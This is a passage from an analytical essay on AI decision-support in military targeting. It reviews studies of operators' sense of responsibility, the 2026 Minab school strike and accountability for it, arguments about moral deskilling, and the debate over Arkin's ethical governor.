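The risk scale and the recommendation both lowered the cadets' ratings of their own responsibility, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The clearest finding is therefore that even information without advice made the cadets say they were less responsible. This matters for targeting because militaries often defend decision support by saying that it only informs people. Still, a rating of 59 is well toward the "entirely responsible" end.

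The cadets' estimates of the delay, however, did not change significantly with the level of help. They averaged about 381 milliseconds after moral decisions and about 354 after the others, which suggests a weaker sense of agency when the choice was hard, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted.

Salatino and colleagues also conclude that the recommendations changed the cadets' moral choices, because the share of decisions with the lowest expected loss rose from 92.6 percent with the risk scale to 95.8 percent with a recommendation. But the share with the range display alone was 94.1 percent, which did not differ significantly from either. The overall rate of attacks did not change significantly, and the recommendations had little room to change it. By the researchers' formula, attacking was better in seven of the 15 moral set-ups, holding fire was better in seven, and one was a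 tie. A cadet who followed every recommendation would have attacked about half the time, which is close to the 54 percent of moral trials in which the cadets did attack.

The same team then varied the machine's advice in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Cadets again played drone operators and decided whether to attack based on the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They did one block of trials alone, one with an aggressive AI and one with a conservative AI. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally hard trials, and the cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI than when they worked alone.

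Cadets also rated their responsibility lower with the conservative adviser, a machine that favored restraint. If they did so only to escape blame for killing, they should have needed the excuse less with this adviser. Apparently any adviser makes the decision feel more shared.

The 2025 experiment found a stronger implicit sense of agency in the morally hard trials than in the others. The increase was associated with the kind of decision, not with the presence of an AI, so it is not evidence that working with an AI made the cadets feel more in control. The pilot, run by the same laboratory with a similar task, found the opposite effect. Its cadets took 4.6 seconds on average to make moral decisions, compared with 2.3 to 2.8 seconds for the others, and estimates of a brief delay may be sensitive to such differences. The conflicting results are a reason not to rely heavily on intentional binding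 in this setting.

The effect on stated responsibility has held up better. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers, this time with civilians and infrastructure among the things at risk. Participants had 15 or four seconds to decide, with or without AI advice, and rated their responsibility after seeing each decision's outcome. The average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 with the longer deadline and 71 with the shorter one, and this drop was largest in the moral trials. The researchers interpret the deadline's effect as support for the idea that hurried people rely too much on machines, but the ratings do not show that anyone followed the advice more often under pressure. The only effect they report on the rate of attacks came from the type of scenario.

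In three experiments, people said they were less responsible when a machine helped them. On a 200-point scale, the drop was 25 points in the pilot but only six in the last study. A lower rating can be accurate, because a cadet who had help from a system did contribute a little less to the decision than one who worked alone. Saying so is not evidence of a weakened conscience. To show a loss of responsibility that should worry an army, researchers would have to find that people who felt less responsible also checked less carefully or accepted more deaths.

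None of the three experiments gave cadets a human adviser for comparison, and advice from a colleague might well lower feelings of responsibility as much as advice from a machine. In Tossell and colleagues' study of American cadets, human and robot advisers changed moral choices about equally often.

### Taking orders and giving them

There is better evidence on how people feel when they obey a human being. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, recruited 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key that gave the victim a real, painful electric shock, and each shock earned the agent five cents. In one condition, the agent chose freely while the commander watched. In the other, the commander stood beside her and told her each time whether to give the shock, and both earned the money. The agent and commander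 each estimated the delay between the keypress and a tone.

| Role | Average estimated delay | Responsibility rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent following orders | 487 ms | 41% |
| Commander giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander only watching | 475 ms | Not reported |

Agents who followed orders felt less agency on both measures. The commander, who had made the decision, said she felt responsible, but the delay seemed as long to her when she gave the orders as when she only watched. By the implicit measure, then, neither the commander nor the agent felt that she had caused the shock.

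That conclusion may be too bleak. Commanders spoke their orders while agents pressed a key, and the feeling of agency depends partly on moving one's own body. Caspar and colleagues recognized this and ran a second experiment in which commanders also pressed a key. But each person then judged the delay after her own keypress, so the two roles could no longer be compared directly. The researchers suspect that commanders in the first experiment rated themselves as highly responsible because they knew they should. But those ratings may just as well have been sincere, and the delay estimates may have mostly reflected who had pressed the key.

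Obeying a person seems to weaken the sense of responsibility much more than taking advice from a machine. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the Belgian cadets' ratings fell by about 13 points with the pilot's recommendations and by about three with the AI in the last study. The women's ratings fell by 48 points when they followed orders. The participants and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that software lacks the authority of a superior officer. It also suggests that an army concerned about its operators' sense of responsibility should look first at how commanders tell them to treat the software.

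Military training may itself lower the sense of agency. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, gave a similar shock task to 38 junior cadets and 39 civilian students. Orders weakened the civilians' implicit sense of agency but made no significant difference to the cadets'. The cadets' sense of agency was already lower when they chose freely, so the result does not show that they resisted the effect of orders. It made no difference whether a ranked officer or a civilian gave the orders.

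The second part of that research compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The seniors, who had trained as officers, had a stronger sense of agency in free choices than the privates, though they lost some of it under orders. Selection does not seem to explain this, because the junior cadets who stayed in the military had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. The researchers suggest that officers learn to see themselves as accountable. This remains a guess, because they tested different people at each stage of training, but it is encouraging for anyone who designs training for targeting staff.

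These results also make the 2023 pilot harder to interpret. If some cadets have a weak sense of agency to begin with, a machine can't reduce it much, so the lack of change in their estimates of delay is poor evidence that AI leaves the sense of agency intact.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) puts it at 175 or more, and Iranian state media's figures, which the American broadcaster KEYT repeated, add up to 182.

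Two American officials told The Intercept in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. The American military had once classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound had caused the damage. This means that the missile went where officers aimed it and the error was in the choice of target, though it does not show that anyone knew the building was a school.

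Accounts of how that happened are second-hand, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, relaying The New York Times, reports that officers at US Central Command produced the coordinates from outdated data. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019. Nobody involved in the strike saw the note, because the systems holding the information were not connected. O'Connor mentions reports of "ignored warnings", which is a more serious charge because ignoring a warning is a choice, while an officer who never received it may have done nothing wrong.

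AI's role in the school strike is still disputed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the early speculation about AI wrong. In September, a Bloomberg investigation reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes that investigation under a headline that makes AI sound like the only cause. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

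These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. If people let the record of the building go out of date and the software then drew on it, the original error was human and the software passed it on. Relying too much on the software would also be a human failing. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether an officer working without Maven would have looked at a recent picture of the building. The critics would have a strong case if staff routinely checked recent pictures before the software arrived and then stopped, but if staff had always trusted the list, they could have hit the school without any AI.

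The Minab strike shows how little each person in a chain of decisions might have to answer for. The analyst in 2019 did the job properly. Whoever maintained the target list could reply that the note never arrived, and the officers who produced the coordinates could reply that the list showed a naval base. For a commander who approved the strike, the site was one of more than a thousand that day. The officials who cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians made no decision about Minab. None of these people has spoken publicly, so these replies are hypothetical, but several would be fair. An official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved multiple layers of possible missteps.

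Nine months later, no one in the American government has publicly answered for the deaths. President Trump first blamed Iran. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged in May that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. By July the administration had not directly accepted blame, although an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. Members of Congress called on the Pentagon that month to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but it had not done so by November 26.

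Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the UN mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Families of the dead testified at a first civil hearing in Tehran in late November, according to *‘They never came home’* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet, but an Iranian court cannot in practice make American officers attend.

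Minab is evidence about accountability, not about whether the people in the chain felt less responsible, and some of them may be in great distress. So far it also doesn't fit Elish's pattern, because the government has not blamed a junior operator. That could change if the Pentagon publishes a report that names the officer who approved the target but leaves out the people who let the list go out of date.

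### Assigning duties in advance

One remedy is to decide who answers for what before anything goes wrong. In 2019 the countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms, endorsed guiding principles on autonomous weapons. One principle is that humans must remain responsible and that states should consider this responsibility across a weapon's entire life cycle. For decision-support systems, this could mean naming one person to answer for the age and quality of the data, another for testing, another for the score at which someone becomes a target, and others for each update and the review after a strike.

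A scheme like this might have prevented the strike on Minab. If an officer had been required to certify that someone had looked at a recent picture of every site on the list, someone would have had to notice the school or sign a false statement. The scheme would also protect operators from being blamed for failures they had little control over, because investigators could trace an error to the stage where it arose.

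But requiring more signatures also divides the work among more people. If each person certifies only one stage, everyone can reasonably assume that the others have caught any serious problem, like the students listening to the seizure. The reported failure at Minab occurred between two systems, and the people responsible for each could have certified their own system in good faith. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for the connections between stages, with the authority to stop the work when information is not getting through. Even then, formally assigning responsibility may not change how people behave. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, telling participants that they were responsible did not make them check more thoroughly.

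The other main proposal relies on command responsibility, an established doctrine in the laws of war. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is attractive because it applies to the people higher up who decide how many analysts to employ and how far to trust the software. Caspar and colleagues' experiment suggests that people who act through others may not feel that they caused what happens, and the doctrine also corrects for this.

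Command responsibility is hard to apply to AI targeting, partly because a commander can be responsible for a subordinate's crime only if there was a crime. An analyst who honestly mistakes a school for a naval base has probably not committed one, and software can't commit one. The more convincingly each person in the chain can plead an honest mistake, the harder it is to hold a commander responsible on this basis. The United States has also not joined the International Criminal Court, though its military has its own rules on command responsibility.

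Commanders have more direct duties that don't depend on a subordinate's guilt. The laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab showed a failure to take such precautions. On that view, investigators should ask whether it was feasible to check the building, who could have ordered the check, and why that person did not. Military discipline can also punish negligence that falls short of a war crime. These measures are more likely than a war crimes trial to hold accountable a commander who approved a system without asking how old its data was.

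Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Regular checks after strikes would let an army learn from its errors, and might also strengthen operators' sense of responsibility. At present, Mara approves a strike and opens the next file. If her unit sent her a report a month later on who had been in the house, she would find it harder to think of her part as paperwork.

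*Who is controlling whom?* considers reversing the usual roles, so that the AI oversees a human who remains the main actor. The person who acts would then be closer to the moral decision than one who supervises a machine. In targeting, an officer might choose a site and the software might warn her that the building had changed since its record was last updated. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The software would need to issue warnings selectively, though. If it attached one to every file, officers would have to dismiss most warnings to get any work done, and after a mistake the log would show that the officer had been warned.

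## Whether operators lose the skill of moral judgment

In her first month, Mara would have stopped at the message to the brother. After thousands of files, she reads it and moves on, although she has the time and authority to refuse. This may be an example of what critics call moral deskilling. They argue that moral judgment is a skill people keep only by using it, and that operators lose that practice when software makes the judgments for them. If the critics are right, longer deadlines and better screens will not be enough, because operators will have lost the skill they need to make use of them.

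### Vallor's argument from practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor made this argument before Schwarz did. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) starts from Aristotle, who thought that people become honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first by copying an honest person. They learn not to lie, and they also learn to judge whom to tell, when and how much. Aristotle called this practical wisdom *phronesis*. Vallor adds that an officer who means well but lacks this skill will still get things wrong, though the skill alone does not make anyone virtuous, since an officer may see what is right and not do it.

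The word "deskilling" comes from studies of factory work, where automated tools made machinists' skills less valuable. Vallor thinks a loss of skill can matter even if the machine does the job better. Many people regret the decline of handicrafts even though factories make comparable goods, and she considers moral skill far more valuable than craft skill.

Most of Vallor's examples are autonomous weapons, but one is close to decision support. Researchers at West Point wrote an algorithm that ranked members of a terrorist network as targets and tended to place mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She asks what moral skill officers would still need if they relied on such rankings, and later on software that also chose between killing and capture. They might only have to relay the software's decisions accurately.

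Vallor also argues that people who supervise such a system are fit to overrule its decisions only if they have made many similar ones themselves and had others correct their mistakes. Officers who chose targets before the software arrived have that experience, but their replacements may never get it, and so may never develop that judgment. The veterans' judgment could also fade, but Vallor's point applies mainly to newcomers, so an army might notice nothing wrong until its experienced officers retired.

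One objection is that soldiers have always made snap decisions, with no time for moral reflection. Vallor replies that a snap decision is likely to be good only if the person has practiced. She concedes that office computers gave many workers more demanding tasks, and that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question. She also accepts that legal templates and decision trees could deskill officers without any automation. Israel's standing limits on civilian deaths are one such template.

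### Anders and the substitute conscience

In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on Günther Anders, the philosopher who wrote to the former pilot Claude Eatherly about Hiroshima. Anders believed that modern people suffer from "Promethean shame", a sense of inferiority to the things they make, because manufacturers can repair and improve products indefinitely while people are born with limited abilities and then decay. People who measure themselves against machines come to see their own slowness and hesitation as defects. Schwarz thinks they then turn to machines for authority and absolution.

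In 1956 Anders described computers as "electronic conscience automatons" that take over responsibility for a decision while the human stands aside, relieved and triumphant. In a later letter to Adolf Eichmann's son Klaus, he argued that machines exist for maximum performance and that people who work with them adapt to the same standard. He called such people *mitmaschinell*, which Schwarz translates as "co-machinistic". A co-machinistic operator would think of a good decision as a fast and efficient one.

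Vallor's concern is that operators get too little practice at moral judgment, but Schwarz's account suggests they may get a great deal of the wrong kind. Schwarz compares targeting software to a phone that shows a red symbol when a message arrives. She now anticipates the symbol and is ready to respond. She suspects that military interfaces similarly teach operators to treat alerts as prompts to act, though she notes that researchers have studied these interfaces too little. If she is right, more hours at the screen would worsen an operator's judgment.

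The evidence for Promethean shame is thin. In Holbrook and colleagues' online drone experiment, participants rated the robot's ability well above their own, which resembles the sense of inferiority Anders described. But someone can think a machine is better at identifying targets without feeling ashamed or accepting it as a moral authority. Several cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study said they distrusted a computer's morals, even if their choices didn't always reflect this.

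Schwarz also uses the phrase "ethical muscle memory", which she takes from David Whetham of King's College London. It means people find it easier to do the right thing if they have already worked through a similar situation. She argues that this memory atrophies when machines take on morally relevant decisions. In support, she cites Cummings, who listed "skill degradation" among the possible drawbacks of decision aids. Cummings was writing about how well people perform with such aids, and Schwarz extends the point to ethical thinking.

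### Ethics as engineering

Schwarz believes that people increasingly apply the machine's standard to ethics itself, treating a moral question as a problem whose best answer can be calculated with enough data. One of her examples is the Moral Machine, an online game from MIT that asks whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Players in 233 countries and territories made nearly 40 million choices. The researchers warned policymakers against simply following the results, but Schwarz worries that people will mistake a survey of preferences for moral deliberation. Philosophers use such dilemmas to make people examine their reasons, but the game collects only their choices.

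In their first experiment with Belgian cadets, Salatino and colleagues similarly tracked how often cadets chose the option that would kill fewer people on average. This is a sensible experimental measure, but it would not have distinguished a cadet who refused on principle to kill some allies to save others from one who miscalculated the expected deaths.

Schwarz's main example is the "ethical governor", a program designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his collaborators for armed robots. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes how the governor checks each lethal action the robot proposes against a set of constraints, including the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the action violates a constraint, the governor stops the robot from firing, notifies its planning software so that the robot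 can look for another course of action, and tells the operator which constraint the action violated.

A few boxes on the operator's simple screen show whether the governor has granted or denied permission to fire. If the governor has denied it, the operator can click on "More Info" for the reason, such as a ban on damaging cultural property. She can override the refusal only together with a second operator, by entering a validation key. The robot may then fire, and both operators are responsible. The designers hoped this would close the responsibility gap. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) added a "responsibility advisor" for use before a mission.

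Some wrongs would never appear on this screen. If the robot mistakes a fighter who is laying down his weapon for a lawful target, or a harmless object for a gun, the governor applies the right rules to a false description. Hackers once got an image classifier to identify a turtle as a rifle. Schwarz also points out that the acceptable number of civilian deaths may itself be set too high. Under Israel's "Collateral Damage 5" directive, a governor would have permitted a strike expected to kill five civilians.

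The governor would also miss cases in which every fact is correct and the law allows the attack. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre was with a sniper team near the Afghan border when a girl of five or six came toward them with some goats. She was scouting for the Taliban, which in Scharre's view made her a lawful target. Shooting her was unthinkable to the team, and nobody mentioned the possibility when they discussed the failed mission afterward. A governor that contained only the law and the rules of engagement could have permitted the shot. It would probably permit the attack on Mara's man too, because a man who tells his brother he wants to surrender has not yet surrendered.

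*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* defends Arkin's design because the robot cannot fire until it has satisfied every rule, unless a human overrides it. A robot also does not fear for its own safety, so it can hold fire in doubtful cases where a soldier might rightly shoot in self-defense. This answers part of Schwarz's criticism well, because a program that stops some unlawful attacks is useful even if it misses other wrongs.

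Schwarz expects operators to trust the governor and to treat its screen as a prompt to kill. But operators who trust it should also accept its refusals. The danger is that a tired operator could take "permission granted" to mean that the attack is morally acceptable, when it means only that the program found no violation of its rules. The designers could reduce this risk by changing the message to "no legal violation found", though an operator who had seen it a thousand times might stop noticing the difference.

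### Schwarz's criticism of "responsible AI"

Schwarz's recent essays extend this criticism from one program to military ethics in general. In *On the new demise of ethics*, Schwarz argues that calculation reduces the target to a set of data points and the operator to an administrator of a calculation about who may die. She defines moral agency as the capacity to take responsibility in relation to others, which requires room to reflect on one's own position and theirs. She wants armies to ask more of the people in AI-enabled war and to get them into the habit of seeing the figures on a screen as human beings.

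Schwarz's September 2026 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, discusses "responsible AI", a label for efforts to build responsibility into the design and management of military AI systems. She considers these efforts important but objects that they mostly concern legal compliance, and not everything lawful is ethical. The word "responsibility" comes from Latin terms for pledging something in return, so for Schwarz it involves answering to other people, including those affected by the use of force. A system could pass every legal review without anyone doing this.

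*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from an American defense education center, raises similar concerns. It warns against confusing traceability with accountability, and argues that every option open to leaders causes harm that leaves a "moral residue". A governor that reports permission as granted or denied cannot convey that residue.

Schwarz goes too far when she calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". An army can let software spend an hour searching for targets and then give an officer a day to decide. Procedures can also prevent harm that a good conscience would not. The officers who supplied the coordinates for the school in Minab may all have been thoughtful people, but they needed a recent picture of the building.

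Her criticism of "responsible AI" is also about institutions and their language. It is not evidence that operators have lost the skill of moral judgment, since an officer can fill in a compliance form and still agonize over the strike.

### Whether moral judgment fades like flying

Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, writes that AI-enabled weapons "progressively close the spaces and limit the capacities" that moral agency requires. Losing the space for judgment is different from losing the capacity for it. An operator who has had no opportunity to exercise judgment for a year may still be capable of it, and the way to find out is to let her exercise it again.

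Researchers have tested for a similar loss of skill in airline pilots, who now fly mostly by autopilot. In a 2014 study, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even if they rarely practiced it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. This is worrying for targeting because nearly all the work is thinking.

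Medicine offers a closer parallel, because the skill involved is noticing. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of these procedures before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22 percent afterward. Something else may have changed in the meantime, but the drop fits the idea that doctors who get used to a machine's prompts look less carefully without them. Mara's failure to react to the message could be a similar lapse.

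The evidence from office work is weaker. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) cites a survey in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, but people can use a skill less on a particular task without losing it.

Almost nobody has measured decay in moral judgment itself. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature is mostly conceptual and narrative reviews, with few empirical studies. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, calls research on how autonomous weapons might affect their users morally "sparse". Güneysu calls moral deskilling a "tangible threat" because soldiers acquire military virtues by repetition on the job, but this only restates the theory.

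Moral decay would also be harder to measure than a pilot's loss of skill. An examiner can tell when a pilot has lost track of the plane's position. But if Mara no longer stops at messages like the one to the brother, she may have become callous, or her judgment may have improved because she has learned that most such messages are ruses. To tell which, her army would have to find out what became of the people who sent the messages.

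The need for feedback is also a problem for the deskilling argument. Vallor says that people become experts by learning from their mistakes and being corrected. But Azmat Khan found that the American military seldom investigated its strikes on the ground. Many of the people who chose the targets therefore probably never learned whether they had been right. Years of practice without feedback may make people faster and more confident without improving their judgment, so choosing targets without AI may have been poor training in moral judgment.

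A proper test would follow the same analysts over time. Researchers could have them judge files without the software, once before their unit adopts it and again a year later, with equal time for each file. Some files would contain a reason to spare a lawful target. If these analysts got worse at spotting such reasons while colleagues who still worked by hand did not, that would be the first direct evidence for the critics' claim.

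### How much practice soldiers had

Vallor wrote in a later paper that soldiers can acquire virtues such as courage and discipline only in war, not in a classroom or a simulator. Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, replies that the average modern soldier sees far too little war to form habits there. Hovd also argues that if people could learn these virtues only in war, members of Congress would have no basis for judging how the army behaves. Hovd thinks military courage is ordinary courage in a new setting, so a decent person who goes to war mainly has to learn what is going on.

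Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between soldiers and villagers at My Lai. Vallor also admires him. Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around them. He was a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd suggests that this background and his military experience prepared him to act as he did. That is plausible, but one life story is weak evidence, especially since some of the men who shot the villagers presumably also went to church.

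Soldiers can also learn bad habits in war. During the Iraq war, the psychiatrist Christopher Warner and colleagues surveyed soldiers in an American brigade about unethical conduct. Soldiers who had seen more combat were more likely to have engaged in misconduct, and combat exposure was its strongest predictor.

Targeting analysts may handle more possible strikes in a month than an infantryman sees in a career, so unlike the soldiers Hovd has in mind, they could have real experience to lose. But Cukor recalls that analysts used to spend very little of their time on analysis. Copying coordinates between programs gave them no practice in moral judgment, so software that did only the copying would not weaken that judgment.

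*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* considers the possibility that people who lose technical skills will have more opportunity to develop judgment. But it also warns that people may always give up the same narrow skill, because commanders have good reason to delegate first to whichever system frees the most judgment for other tasks. The article offers no sure way to prevent this. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on drone swarms and crisis management, describes the worst case, in which software routinely takes over exactly where judgment matters most.

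Hovd instead attributes deskilling to a change in the institution rather than in the person. In 1951 the National Basketball Association widened the lane near the basket from 6 to 12 feet, partly to limit tall stars such as George Mikan. Mikan was as good a player as before, but his particular strengths counted for less. Similarly, an operator whose menu lists only identification errors still has her moral skill but can't use it to affect the result.

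According to Hovd, moral knowledge can move from people into procedures or technology mostly without harm, as long as the institution keeps it. The old Israeli procedure of discussion and legal review contained some of this knowledge. When the army stopped requiring that procedure for junior militants, the knowledge no longer protected them, even if every officer still had it. Dropping the requirement explains what officers described in Gaza better than atrophy of their judgment does, because the change took place within weeks and judgment is unlikely to decay that fast.

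### Training judgment with and without AI

Designers could also use AI to train moral judgment. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014) proposed automating only tasks in which people consistently make intolerable errors. In other tasks, software would point out morally important features of a situation or give soldiers feedback on their decisions. Mara's software could highlight the message to the brother, or show her that she now approves files she would have questioned a year ago. But Vallor doubted that market and cultural forces would favor such uses.

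Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, apply the argument to the US Army's staff school, where both are instructors. They support using AI and accept that it can reduce bias, but they argue that staff officers who repeatedly accept its good recommendations without thinking form a habit of not thinking. They therefore want officers to learn staff procedures both with and without AI, and to be trained against overreliance. They also give a practical reason, which is that officers may lose access to the software in war and have to plan without it. They offer no data on whether such training works, and they deliberately avoid judging whether Israeli officers lost moral skill.

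A Hungarian experiment shows problems that can arise when AI is used for teaching. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes "Major Plato", a simulation based on a large language model that officer cadets at Ludovika University used during a semester of military ethics. Cadets made a series of decisions with incomplete information, and the program responded with consequences or counterarguments. Simulated subordinates sometimes helped and sometimes only appeared to help.

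Many cadets worked out what the program seemed to reward. They quickly settled on stock terms such as "proportionality" and "necessity", even where these did not fit the situation, and repeatedly chose "safe" options that made little operational sense. Some treated robots as a risk-free substitute for soldiers and accepted more danger to civilians. Others gave more thorough reasons over time, and several referred to the simulation when explaining decisions in later field exercises. The course had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the program, but it does show that cadets can learn to sound ethical without judging any better.

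The article therefore recommends that instructors grade the reasons cadets give in discussion afterward, not whether their answers match the AI's. Cadets should form a first impression before they consult the AI, and note when and why its advice changes their minds. The program should show alternatives and uncertainty, and make cadets name the people a decision would harm.

Ordinary discussion may also work. Warner and colleagues surveyed the brigade in Iraq before and after its leaders used film clips to discuss battlefield ethics with their soldiers. The share who reported needless damage to private property fell from about 14 to 5 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36 to 59 percent. The study had no comparison group, so the training may not explain all of the change, and soldiers may have learned which answers their leaders wanted.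 But the soldiers were describing conduct in a real war, which a simulation cannot measure.

To combine these ideas, Mara's unit could give her a closed case twice a week without the software's score and ask her to write down what she would do and why. A colleague who knows how the case ended would then go through it with her. This would take only about two hours, but her commander would have to accept that she approved fewer targets that week.

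## Whether detached killing is worse killing

A commander who accepts fewer targets so that an operator can use her judgment must think her judgment is worth having. Critics of AI targeting usually assume that it is. But if a detached operator would kill the same people as a thoughtful one, or fewer people, the critics need to explain why an army should prefer the thoughtful one.

### Two reasons to value moral agency

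The critics argue that working through AI targeting software weakens operators' moral agency, and that moral agency in people who kill is valuable. If both premises are true, they count against using the software, but armies might still be right to use it if the benefits were large enough.

The first premise is a psychological claim that may turn out to be false. If it is true, the objection depends on why moral agency is valuable. If moral agency is valuable because it restrains violence, the objection would fail if detached operators wrongly killed no more people than thoughtful ones did. Alternatively, moral agency may matter for its own sake. Casualty figures could not refute this version of the objection, which holds that a lawful strike on the right man is worse when the person who approves it does not grasp what she is doing.

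Renic and Schwarz mainly argue that losing moral agency endangers the limits on military force. They also write that many people find the process of systematic killing repellent because of what it does to the moral status of the killers and the killed.

### Fear, rage and the humane soldier

The case against the restraint version starts from how badly soldiers can behave when frightened or angry. Dawes (2022), in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, quotes Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin's argument that autonomous weapons would not get scared or seek revenge, and could stop killing the instant it was no longer lawful.

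Heller relies on cognitive psychology to argue that soldiers stereotype people, cling to first impressions, and judge worse when tired, overloaded or under stress. He thinks it is almost impossible to train people out of these faults in anything like combat. In a 2023 article, he concluded that "humans are the problem, not the solution" when it comes to obeying the laws of war.

Defenders of autonomous weapons accuse critics of comparing the machines with an ideal soldier, reflective and compassionate, when most people who fight are confused, distressed and volatile. Renic and Schwarz accept that this ideal has little to do with most of war. But they quote the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who wrote that cold violence "should disturb us far more than the beast of rage in man."

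Much of Arkin's case does not apply to decision support. An analyst in an office has no reason to fear for her life, so she already has the main advantage that Arkin sees in a robot, whether or not she uses AI. She can still be angry, though. One of the Israeli officers who used Lavender trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, and that may have been wise. But software doesn't remove anger from a war if angry people choose its settings, and the officer's commanders were shouting for more targets and had raised the number of civilian deaths they would accept.

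Emotion also restrains people. The soldiers who could not shoot a bathing enemy were probably acting on emotion rather than calm reasoning about the law. A system that removed all feeling from the decision would remove pity along with the desire for revenge, and nobody knows which changes more decisions.

Dawes, who has studied Japanese and other war criminals of the Second World War, rejects Arkin's diagnosis. He argues that atrocities come mostly from systems and seldom from cruel or panicking individuals. He thinks most harm to civilians comes from mistakes, from "collateral damage" and from armies slowly getting used to deaths they should not accept. If he is right, removing emotion would prevent only a small part of that harm.

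This is a good reply to Arkin, but it is also a problem for the critics. If the system largely determines what soldiers do, individual conscience may not restrain them much. At Józefów, only about a dozen men in Battalion 101 accepted their commander's offer to excuse them. The critics can answer that a few people sometimes make a great difference, as Hugh Thompson did at My Lai, and that systems do harm by silencing such people. Moral agency is therefore an unreliable restraint, but still worth keeping.

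### Heller and his critics

In their reply to Heller's 2023 article, Schwarz and Renic deny that any criticism of autonomous weapons depends on soldiers being mostly good. They argue that Heller himself relies on an ideal, because he compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. One of his accuracy figures, 94.78 percent for recognizing objects, came from a company's own material. Another, nearly 95 percent for detecting weapons, came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places like shopping malls and hotels.

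They would rather judge a system by what it does, a principle they take from the management theorist Stafford Beer. Their example is Maven, and they quote a description of its users approving targets in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" They call the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith."

Heller answered that his critics' "anthropo-optimism" is also faith. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon obeys the laws of war there at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state that wants to use it must show this. He expects some weapons to meet this standard at sea or in the air fairly soon, but thinks they may never meet it in crowded cities. He promises to join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if his prediction fails. He doesn't think his critics have said what would change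 their minds.

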